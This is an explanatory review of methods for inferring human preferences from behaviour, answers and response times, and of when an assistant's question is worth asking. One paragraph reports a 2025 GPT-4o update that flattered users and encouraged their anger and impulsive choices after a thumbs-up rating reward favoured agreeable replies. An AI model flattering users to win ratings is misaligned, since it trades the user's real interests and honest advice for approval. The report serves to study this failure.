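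GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings and 0.95 with a model that assumes rational choice. When the researchers replaced the sweets with electric shocks, its correlation with people's rankings was 0.87. The experiment can't show whether the inferences were right, because there were no true preferences to check them against. Liu and colleagues connect the result with earlier evidence that people expect others to be more rational than they are. A language model can therefore share this mistake and still seem accurate to human judges. So can any method that researchers evaluate against onlookers' judgements, including the solver that works with Gemini's descriptions.

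Gambles are a narrow test, and a language model that predicts overly rational choices between them may still predict that people give in to doughnuts. Newer models may also differ from the 2024 ones. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that the most advanced reasoning models choose fairly rationally between gambles. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers when the task concerned preferences, but often gave rational answers when it concerned beliefs. Both studies examine the models' own choices and do not retest what the models predict people will choose, although the two were similar in the 2024 models.

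### Training on human choices

Training a language model on records of human decisions is an obvious remedy. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that, without such training, the internal representations of an early 65-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices between gambles poorly. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on people's choices between the gambles in their study predicted those choices about as well as purpose-built machine-learning models.

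*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than specialised psychological models did.

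Critics object that predicting choices well doesn't make Centaur a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. To infer a person's values, an observer often needs to know how that person's limits would affect them in a new situation. If Centaur matches people's choices without having their limits, its predictions may fail outside the kinds of experiments it learned from.

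### Predicting a choice and recovering a value

Centaur is trained to predict what people do. If the walker stops for a doughnut on 70% of trips, the best possible prediction is a 70% chance of stopping, whether the walker loves doughnuts or keeps giving in to temptation. Better prediction therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

An observer could still get the likelihood from a model like Centaur by describing each hypothesis about the person's values and asking what such a person would do. Many psychology experiments pay people in points or money, so the reward is known in the training data from them. This approach resembles that of Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, and also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they choose lunch as when they collect points.

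None of the experiments with language models described here compares an inferred value with independent evidence of what a real person wants. MMToM-QA tests whether a method can identify a simulated person's goal. The food-truck and astronaut experiments, and the ranking of sweets, test whether a method agrees with human onlookers. ROTE, Centaur and the gambles test predictions of what people do. In the closest case, the researchers knew Alice's tastes, but Alice was also a language model.

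### Paying in advance

*Amortised inference* means doing a large amount of computation once, usually to train a network, so that each later inference needs little. Earlier methods did this for a single game or maze. Training a general language model does it for a much wider range of situations, and the developer does most of that training for other reasons. An observer who uses the model as a likelihood doesn't have to write or run a planner, because the model has already learned regularities in how people describe their actions and reasons.

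An observer that relies on a language model uses a model of the person that nobody wrote down. With Ying and colleagues' method, a reader can see in the files that the person has four possible goals and a rationality parameter of 1. A reader who notices that the walker's temptation is missing can change the solver. A language model's assumptions about people are spread across billions of parameters, and they can change with the wording of the question. The gamble predictions, for example, changed when the model reasoned step by step.

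Researchers can investigate these assumptions only by asking many questions and fitting simpler models to the answers. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 psychological models to GPT-4 Turbo's direct predictions. The best fit was a mixture in which some predictions matched people who weigh probabilities accurately and others ignored the probabilities completely. An observer who switches to a newer language model would have to repeat this work, because the new model's assumptions about people may differ.

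## Are people's answers more reliable than their behaviour?

Every method so far has to estimate how often the walker stops for a doughnut against their own wishes, but the walker may be able to tell the observer. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices imply they want. They have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear, or say one thing and do another.

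### What a question can separate

Asking the walker where they would rather eat if both places were open and equally close can set aside their beliefs, habits and opportunities. Asking about a particular stop at the doughnut shop can also reveal that the walker regrets it, which no record of purchases would show.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right. The host can't tell these cases apart from how much the guest eats, but could ask.

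A well-chosen question can also separate motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. Suppose someone can either take $3 and give a stranger $3, or take $4 and give the stranger $1. Choosing the equal split could show generosity or a dislike of being ahead. A second choice helps to distinguish them, in which the person takes $3 either way and gives the stranger $3 or $5. A generous person gives $5, while someone who only dislikes inequality gives $3. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, gave people many such choices with randomly drawn payoffs. They point out that the usual game, in which a person divides a fixed sum, can't separate the two motives because giving more to the other player also narrows the gap.

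### Engaging with a post and wanting to see it

Social media companies have records of what billions of people click on, and many of those people say they regret the time they spend on the platforms. Kleinberg and colleagues show how this could happen even if a company cared only about its users' welfare. Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. After each post, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue. It still wants more with probability q after each post, and once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it.

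The average session then lasts

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts. The first term counts the posts the user wanted, and the second counts those the user read on impulse after having had enough. Suppose each wanted post is worth 2 points and reading any post takes time worth 1 point. With q at 0.875 and p at 0.5, the user reads nine posts on average, wanted eight of them, and comes out 16 − 9 = 7 points ahead. With both q and p at 0.8, the user also reads nine posts but wanted only five, and comes out just 1 point ahead. A company that measures only the length of sessions can't distinguish these users.

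If the posts became slightly more tempting for the second user, raising p to 0.85, the average session would grow to almost 11 posts and leave the user worse off. The user's reflective side would foresee this and stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter, now called X, that measured how far engagement and stated preferences differ in practice. For each of 806 users in the United States, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a tweet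 for at least two minutes. Users then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary), but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. These political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so for politics, time spent and stated preferences gave conflicting results.

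These differences in stated preference are small, and the audit compared two lists of tweets, not each person's clicks with their answers. It still gives some reason to doubt that people want whatever holds their attention. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, putting the ones the user said they wanted first. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility between political groups, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. The hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore reduce how much they see that makes them angry, while showing them more that they already agree with.

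Some kinds of behaviour match people's answers better than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal achievement. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts. The table shows the average rank correlation between users' stated values and the values in different sets of posts.

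| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by X's algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Posts from accounts that users followed had a correlation of 0.30 with the users' stated values. Following, liking and reposting are ways of choosing what to see or share, while people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learns from arguments and then shows users more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and the data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

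### The same people give the answers

People have the same limited attention and memory when they answer questions as when they act. The wording of a question can reverse their answers. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, one group chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option meant 400 deaths, and only 22% chose it. An observer using the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1 would infer that the certain option was worth 0.94 points more than the gamble to the first group and 1.27 points less to the second.

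Answers also depend on which other options are present. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When a London trip without coffee is added as a third option, 40% choose London with coffee. The Boltzmann formula can't produce this increase, because it only allows a new option to take choices away from the old ones. If nobody picks the trip without coffee, an observer who uses the formula and sees only the three-way choice will infer that Paris is worth log(60/40), or 0.41 points, more than London, compared with 0.85 from the two-way choice. Experiments have found such effects in people choosing between gambles and between products, and in honeybees.

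The observer may also misunderstand which question the person answered. Suppose the walker compares two trips, one to a café that was probably open but turned out to be shut, and one to a café that was probably shut but turned out to be open. The walker could prefer the first because it was the better decision, or the second because it ended in a meal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design may influence which way they choose. An observer who assumes the wrong one will misinterpret even careful, honest answers.

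Economists distrust answers for a more specific reason, which is that saying you would pay for something costs nothing. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and real payments in 83 cases from 28 studies, and found that the hypothetical amount was typically 1.35 times the real one. Someone who would really pay $10 for a meal at the café might say $13.50. The ratio varied a lot between studies and was sometimes much higher. Because people may exaggerate more for some things than for others, comparing their hypothetical payments can give the wrong order of preference.

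Ratings can also mislead when a system learns to earn them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

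Several changes happened at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It does show that explicit input can have the same weakness as clicks. A thumbs-up given seconds after a flattering reply may mean only that the reply was pleasant to read. To find out whether the advice was good, OpenAI would have had to ask a different question, probably later.

Different people also give different answers. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people they hired to compare replies from language models agreed with each other about 73% of the time. People with the same values would agree this often if each independently picked the better reply 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. People who never made mistakes but wanted different things could also agree 73% of the time, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether people disagreed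 because of mistakes or different values.

Fatigue probably makes answers worse too, though it is hard to measure. Milli and colleagues asked people several questions about each of about 20 tweets. They excluded those who failed attention checks, but say they can't rule out an effect of fatigue on the results.

### Why mistakes in answers are easier to model

Answers contain errors too, but these usually take less computing to model than errors in behaviour, because a single choice involves no route to plan. Stanley and colleagues' final model for splits of money has seven parameters, including the weight a person puts on their own payoff, on the stranger's payoff and on being ahead or behind. Nine settings for each parameter give about 4.8 million combinations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, but scoring each one takes only a short sum for each split. They also tried a particle filter.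 In simulations, it was usually several orders of magnitude faster than the full grid, and its estimates had a correlation of more than 0.993 with the grid's.

When models need little computation, researchers can compare more of them, which also helps with specification. Stanley and colleagues tested 526 formulas for how people value a split. In the one they selected, people disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what earlier research had usually found. Participants who had to predict other people's choices also wrongly expected, at first, that people would mind being behind more. An observer who relied on these intuitions would have started with the wrong prior.

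Some models of single choices still require a lot of computation. De Peuter and colleagues use one that explains the effect of the extra London trip. A person in this model has only a rough impression of what each option is worth, and also compares the options feature by feature, sometimes wrongly. They use Bayes' rule to combine this information, then pick the option with the highest expected value. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which is some evidence that London with coffee is a good option. There is no similar evidence for Paris. The person's underlying preferences don't change.

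To calculate the likelihood of a choice, the observer has to average over every impression and comparison the person might have had and, for each of these, over every value the options could really have. De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate the values the person would expect, and used it to train a second network that predicts choices directly. This is amortised inference again, and each new kind of choice needs its own training. For example, a network trained on choices between three options can't handle four.

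The researchers tested the method on four sets of human choices, about hotels, rented homes, cars and the shapes of voting districts. For the districts, people had picked the more compact of two shapes. The new model and the standard Boltzmann formula both gave the chosen option an average probability of about 53%, with the new model ahead by less than one percentage point. (These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes.) The models differed much more in the preferences they inferred. The researchers compared these with rankings of whole sets of districts that people had made separately, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The new model scored 0.62 and the Boltzmann formula 0.16.

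This is one of the few tests that compare inferred preferences with separate evidence from real people. It shows that two models can predict choices almost equally well but infer different preferences. However, the result depends on careful tuning. With unrestricted settings for human error, the new model scored −0.17. The researchers think this happened because people had different ideas of compactness, and the model treated these differences as errors. They restricted the settings to prevent this, and used one of the six rankings to choose the restrictions.

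A model with context effects didn't always predict better. On the cars, where the researchers had too few sets of options to train on, a simpler method that learns the effects of context from data did slightly better. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same research group, have since used a formula that needs no training to model a different problem, the difficulty of checking a large suggestion.

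### How long the answer took

A person who takes ten seconds to choose between the café and the doughnut shop probably cares less about the difference than someone who answers at once. The *drift-diffusion model* makes this idea precise. It assumes that evidence for the two options builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold a for one of them. If the difference in value is v, the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

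P = 1/(1 + exp(−2av)) and T = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry rule with 2a as beta, so the model adds a prediction about time without changing the prediction about choices.

Decision times are most useful when one option is much better than the other. With a set to 1, a person picks the better option 98.2% of the time if v is 2, and 99.8% of the time if v is 3. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell these two values of v apart. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, a drop of almost a third, and that difference is much easier to detect.

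Fitting a drift-diffusion model in full takes a lot of computation. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) presents a shortcut. If a choice of the first option counts as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals v/a. The observer can calculate this ratio for each pair of options and use ordinary linear regression to estimate how much the person values each feature. In simulations based on three sets of real data, using response times and choices together identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone, though the times added little when the two options were nearly equal.

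Later work extended the idea to neural networks and to groups of people. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adapts it to reward models trained on people's comparisons, and *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only a few either-or answers can't always adapt to a new person's preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

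*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) deals with the disagreement between people described above. Suppose three quarters of walkers prefer doughnuts by 1 point and the rest prefer the café by 4 points, so the café is better by 0.25 points on average. Each walker answers once, following the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1. About 55% of answers will favour doughnuts, and even an observer with millions of these answers will conclude that people prefer doughnuts. In the drift-diffusion model, the café lovers answer almost twice as fast. Echenique and colleagues prove that an observer can use this difference in speed to recover the true average, even if every answer is anonymous.

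The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold a, so that a quick answer means a strong preference. Someone who answers quickly because they are careless or impatient would get too much influence over the average. The method for individuals has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the time spent reading the question is the same for every pair of options. That is reasonable for a choice between two snacks, but reading two replies from a language model can take anywhere from seconds to minutes. Standard datasets of human comparisons don't record response times, so there has been little chance to test these methods on the answers developers use to train language models. Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. It performed as well as a version that was given the threshold in advance, while using choices alone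 left an error that more data didn't remove.

### Which evidence suits which values

People's answers are probably better evidence than their behaviour about things they do on impulse and later regret, such as smoking or scrolling. Answers are also the only direct evidence about options a person has never had. For example, someone on a street without a café can't show a preference for cafés by going into one, but they can say they would like one.

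Behaviour is better evidence when an honest answer would be embarrassing or when the question is what someone would give up. Many people say they would pay more for fair-trade doughnuts, and sales records show whether they do. Behaviour also helps with trade-offs that people make constantly but have never put into words. If the walker takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, getting wet must be about four times as bad for them as carrying an umbrella for nothing, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Few people could give that figure if asked. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single decisions like this and finds that trade-offs are easier to identify when the situation is more uncertain. We learn almost nothing from days with a 2% or 98% chance of rain because nearly everyone makes the same choice. The method can even work for people who don't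 decide optimally.

When the two kinds of evidence conflict, the observer should consider how each one came about. In the model of impulsive and reflective users, session length is a poor guide to what the user wants, but the decision to open the app is a better one because the reflective side makes it. This fits a report by Milli and colleagues on a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank posts can make users more likely to keep coming back. Coming back is also behaviour, and companies have their own reasons for wanting it, so it is weak evidence that people were better off.

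Stronger evidence would need a measure separate from both the clicks and the original answers. Researchers could randomly assign users to feeds based on either what they click on or what they ask for, then check months later which group was more satisfied and which had changed its mind about what it wanted. The Twitter audit covered each user's feed at a single moment, so it can't show whether people would still have endorsed their answers after using a feed based on them.

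## When does asking cost less than inferring?

Interpreting an answer usually takes far less computation than interpreting an action, because the Bradley–Terry rule gives the likelihood of a comparison without running a planner.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, measured the difference on Atari video games. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from recordings of play and from labels that show which recording in a pair is better. A neural network first learns to summarise each screen as 64 numbers, called features. A reward function is then a list of 64 weights, and the total reward of a recording is

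R = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₄Φ₆₄

where each w is a weight and each Φ is the sum of one feature over the whole recording. These sums don't depend on the weights, so the computer calculates them only once. With 12 recordings, testing a new reward function takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and a comparison of the totals.

With one label for each of the 66 pairs that twelve recordings form, an ordinary laptop drew 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL took more than 10 hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample, because the computer had to train a new player for the proposed rewards. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

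The five-minute figure excludes the time needed to train the network that produces the features. Getting a computer to play well also requires training a player on the inferred rewards, so the method still needs a planner, but only after inference. The labels in the main tests matched the real game scores, so they contained none of the mistakes that people make.

Players trained on the average of the sampled reward functions beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, they scored 391 on average, compared with 32 for the best recording. But the inferred rewards contained a serious error. A Breakout player that never releases the ball scores nothing, yet the sampled reward functions gave it an average of 41 points, about three times what they gave the best of four partly trained players. Brown and colleagues added two recordings,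 one of the idle player, ranked below all the others, and one of a strong player, ranked above them. When they ran the inference again, the idle player's average fell to −5. An observer who can repeat the inference in minutes has time to look for such errors and ask about them.

Demonstrations were sometimes the better evidence in small grid worlds, where planning is quick. With more than five optimal demonstrations, standard Bayesian IRL clearly outperformed Bayesian REX, which had no labels in this test and had to treat random behaviour as the worse option in each pair. When the demonstrations were flawed but ranked, Bayesian REX always did better. Inferring values from observed behaviour is worthwhile if the person is skilled and the planner is fast, but people's everyday decisions often meet neither condition.

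### How many questions does it take?

A perfect yes/no answer can at best halve the number of equally likely hypotheses. Nine answers can separate at most 512 hypotheses and ten can separate 1,024, so an observer with 1,000 hypotheses needs at least ten answers. For a million hypotheses, the minimum rises only to 20. Inverse planning scales much worse, because a thousand times as many hypotheses take a thousand times as many planner runs.

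Mistakes increase the number of questions. If each answer is right with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, an answer carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the information in a perfect answer that halves the possibilities. The table shows roughly how many questions an observer needs on average, at the very least, to identify one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses almost for certain.

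| Answers that are right | Most information per answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 84% | 0.37 bits | 27 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 84 |

If the people OpenAI hired to compare replies all had the same values, an accuracy of 84% in judging which reply fit those values better would explain how often they agreed with each other. Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. Someone whose answer depends on the wording will probably make the same mistake each time the question is worded the same way.

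Poorly chosen questions also provide less information. If 90% of the hypotheses predict a yes, even a perfect answer provides only 0.47 bits on average, and identifying one of 1,000 hypotheses takes at least 21 such questions. An observer can look for better questions by calculating what each hypothesis predicts for each possible question. For 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 questions, that means a million likelihoods, which are quick to compute if they don't require a planner.

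People may not answer a question, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights the information in an answer by the chance of getting one. It estimates that chance from how often people have answered questions with the same number of options. Suppose ranking six lunches would provide 2 bits but only 20% of people would do it, while choosing between two would provide 0.6 bits and 80% would do it. The ranking would then provide an average of 0.4 bits per request, less than the 0.48 bits from the simple choice.

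### The full bill

If a comparison takes 15 seconds, 27 take almost seven minutes. That may be reasonable for a robot that will work in someone's home for years, but not for an app that recommends one lunch. Inferring values from existing records takes none of the user's time, but someone has to build a model of the person, check it and pay for the computing.

The balance depends on how many people the same model can serve. In an example with invented prices, a company wants to learn its users' tastes in food. Building and testing a model that infers them from past orders costs $200,000. The alternative is to ask each user 20 questions, which takes five minutes. If the company values a user's time at $20 an hour, that comes to $1.67 per user. The number of users at which inference becomes cheaper is

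$200,000 / ($1.67 − computing cost per user)

| Computing cost per user | Users needed before inference is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $2.00 | Never cheaper |
| $1.00 | 300,000 |
| $0.50 | 171,000 |
| $0.10 | 128,000 |
| Nothing | 120,000 |

If the price of computing falls from $2 to $1 per user, inference becomes worthwhile for a company with many users. Below 50 cents, further falls matter much less because most of the remaining cost is building and testing the model. Even if computing were free, a company with 50,000 users would do better to ask them.

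Designing and testing the questions also costs money. If it costs $50,000, the number of users needed for inferring to be cheaper, assuming free computing, falls from 120,000 to 90,000. The calculation also assumes that one model fits everybody and that both methods are equally accurate. If the model leaves out temptation, the company will save money but misjudge the preferences of users who regret their orders.

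### Answers from a language model

A language model can also answer in a person's place, often for much less than a person would charge. Suppose a model's labels are right 75% of the time and cost 1 cent each, while people's are right 84% of the time and cost 10 cents. By the formula above, a dollar buys up to 19 bits of information from the model and less than 4 from people.

That advantage depends on mistakes being independent, and a language model's mistakes often aren't. The 2024 models that expected people to choose between gambles more rationally than they do would have produced thousands of labels with the same bias. A developer can check a sample of the labels against people's answers, but the saving then depends on how many checks are needed.

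The usefulness of a language model's labels also depends on what they are supposed to reveal. A model may be able to judge which of two summaries is clearer. To predict whether this particular walker prefers doughnuts, it can only use what it has learned about people in general and any information it has been given about the walker. Its answer may be a sensible prior, but it isn't new evidence about the walker.

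Simulated people can still be useful for training an assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one language model could play a user with a given task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The developer wouldn't have to pay people to take part in the training. But the assistant would learn to help the simulated user, so any difference between that user and a real one would be another case of misspecification.

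### When is an answer worth its price?

An assistant should ask a question if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies this rule to AI agents, credits the idea to the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, who published it in 1961. The gain is

Σ P(y) × (best expected result after answer y) − (best expected result now)

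where the sum runs over the possible answers y.

Suppose an assistant is ordering lunch for the walker. The right lunch is worth 10 points to the walker and the wrong one 4. From past purchases, the assistant estimates a 0.6 probability that the walker prefers the café. If it orders from the café without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. A perfect answer would raise this to 10, a gain of 2.4.

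Now suppose the walker is busy and gives the right answer only 80% of the time. If they say "café", the probability that they prefer the café rises to 0.48/0.56, or 0.86. If they say "doughnuts", the probability that they prefer doughnuts is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. The assistant should follow the answer in both cases, so it orders the right lunch 80% of the time. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, a gain of 1.2 over not asking. If the interruption takes away 1 point, the question is just worth asking. If it takes away 2, the assistant should order from the café without asking.

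If the walker's answers are right only 60% of the time, the gain is zero. An answer of "doughnuts" would make the two probabilities equal, so the assistant would have no reason to change the order. The answer would still provide a little information about the walker, but it couldn't improve this lunch. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that an answer can also be useful by authorising the assistant to do something. If an answer wouldn't change the assistant's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options, asking the question for information can't be worthwhile.

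The assistant can apply the same rule to a second question. If answers are right 80% of the time, asking again after "café" gains nothing, because the café remains the better choice whatever the walker says next. Asking again after "doughnuts" gains 0.44 points on average, which is less than the 1-point penalty for asking. But if the answer will also guide the next 20 lunches, this gain is about 20 times larger and far exceeds the penalty.

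The option to correct a mistake has the opposite effect. Suppose the walker can exchange a wrong lunch but loses 2 points by doing so. Ordering from the café immediately is then worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2 points on average. Asking first deducts 1 point, so it is worth at most 9, even with a perfect answer.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. At each turn:

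1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes questions and simulates how a user with each of those wishes would reply.
3. For each simulated reply, it updates the scores and estimates how good the best available action would then be.
4. The assistant asks if the expected result, minus the cost of asking and answering, is better than that of acting now. If the user can correct mistakes, the value of acting includes what the assistant would learn from a correction.

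On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned for longer, and adapted less well to whether a question would help.

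Language models played the users in these tests, so the researchers set the costs of asking. REVOIR also uses more computation to save users' time. With five possible wishes, five questions and five actions to consider after each reply, it simulates 25 replies and makes 25 judgements after each, or 625 judgements before the assistant decides whether to ask anything.

### Searching first, and waiting for an answer

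An assistant can sometimes find a preference in old emails or orders without asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that doesn't know whether the records contain the answer. Let r be the probability that they do and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

rα(1 − α)^k / (1 − r + r(1 − α)^k)

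If r and α are both 0.5, the chance of success is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second if the first fails, and 10% for the third if both fail. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each search and 8 for asking. If we ignore delays, the third search would save only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points on average, which is less than the 1 point lost by searching, so the agent should ask after two failed searches.

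Delays can make it better to ask sooner. An agent with other work to do can send its question, continue working and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. But the person may be answering questions from several agents, and each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule applied to each agent separately can always produce the best decisions. They therefore assign separate penalties to searching, interrupting the person, answering and delay.

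The computation needed to find the best plan grows exponentially with the number of tasks. A shortcut is to calculate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the shortcut's plans had an average cost 0.07% above the minimum and 18–31% below that of three common rules. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. An old doughnut order is weaker evidence than a correct answer, because the person who placed it may have regretted it.

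### Choosing questions is a planning problem

The best next question depends on what the assistant could ask after each possible answer. With C possible questions, Y possible answers to each and Z hypotheses about the person, checking every sequence of two questions takes computation proportional to

C² × Y² × Z

With 1,000 yes/no questions and 1,000 hypotheses, looking two questions ahead takes 4 billion operations, and looking three ahead takes 8 trillion. An assistant searching for the best long series of questions therefore faces the same exponential growth in computation as an observer inverting a planner.

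A common shortcut is to ask the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty measured in bits. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain from a language model's own predictions. The method did substantially better than prompting the model to ask good questions, both in 20 Questions and in inferring users' preferences. But information gain doesn't measure how useful the answer is for the assistant's decision, so a question about the walker's favourite colour could provide several bits without affecting the choice of lunch.

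A developer can also do the calculations in advance. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a language model trained to imitate a Bayesian program that selects questions by their information gain. This applies amortised inference to asking. The training didn't transfer well to tasks it hadn't included, so each new kind of task may require further training.

Zhu and colleagues use a two-step search in their assistant, which suggests changes that may be hard for the user to check. They call the general problem ProSE and the planner PROSE-PLAN. The information that a reply provides about how much this difficulty puts the user off is

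κ² g(d)² P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of acceptance and, as before, κ is the user's beta and g(d) is the difficulty of checking a change of size d.

In one illustration, a change of size d is worth d points, checking it subtracts 0.5d² points, and κ is 1. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2. The most informative size is about 3, where the user accepts only 18% of the time but the reply provides three times as much information as it would at size 2. An assistant that always maximised its chance of acceptance would never suggest a change of that size.

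A one-step planner is unlikely to suggest it either, because the benefit comes from making a better suggestion afterwards. PROSE-PLAN looks two steps ahead. In the main test, the assistant could choose from up to 18 changes at each step, so PROSE-PLAN had to check up to 18² × 2² = 1,296 sequences for each hypothesis about the user. Looking ahead through all five steps would mean checking up to about 60 million.

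When changes were hard to check, simulated users reached their preferred goal in 51.5% of runs with PROSE-PLAN, which looks two steps ahead, and 21.5% with a one-step planner. The extra step didn't help when changes were easier to check. In a smaller test, PROSE-PLAN succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but didn't account for information from the first reply. The wrong goal was worth 4 points and the right one 5, so the average result for users rose only from 4.5 to 4.7.

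### Combining questions with observation

An observer can use behaviour to decide what to ask. When a feature varies unusually widely between demonstrations, Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot names that feature and asks for new demonstrations.

The method estimates how much variation is normal by simulating people for every combination of features they might pay attention to. Four features have 16 combinations, but 20 have over a million, so a language model first discards irrelevant features.

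In their 12-person study, the new demonstrations improved the inferred rewards when the robot gave more weight to the feature it had named. With equal weights, the same demonstrations made the rewards worse, by about as much as demonstrations that people gave without guidance. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred this method. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. Answering "no" would take a few seconds and make the new demonstrations unnecessary.

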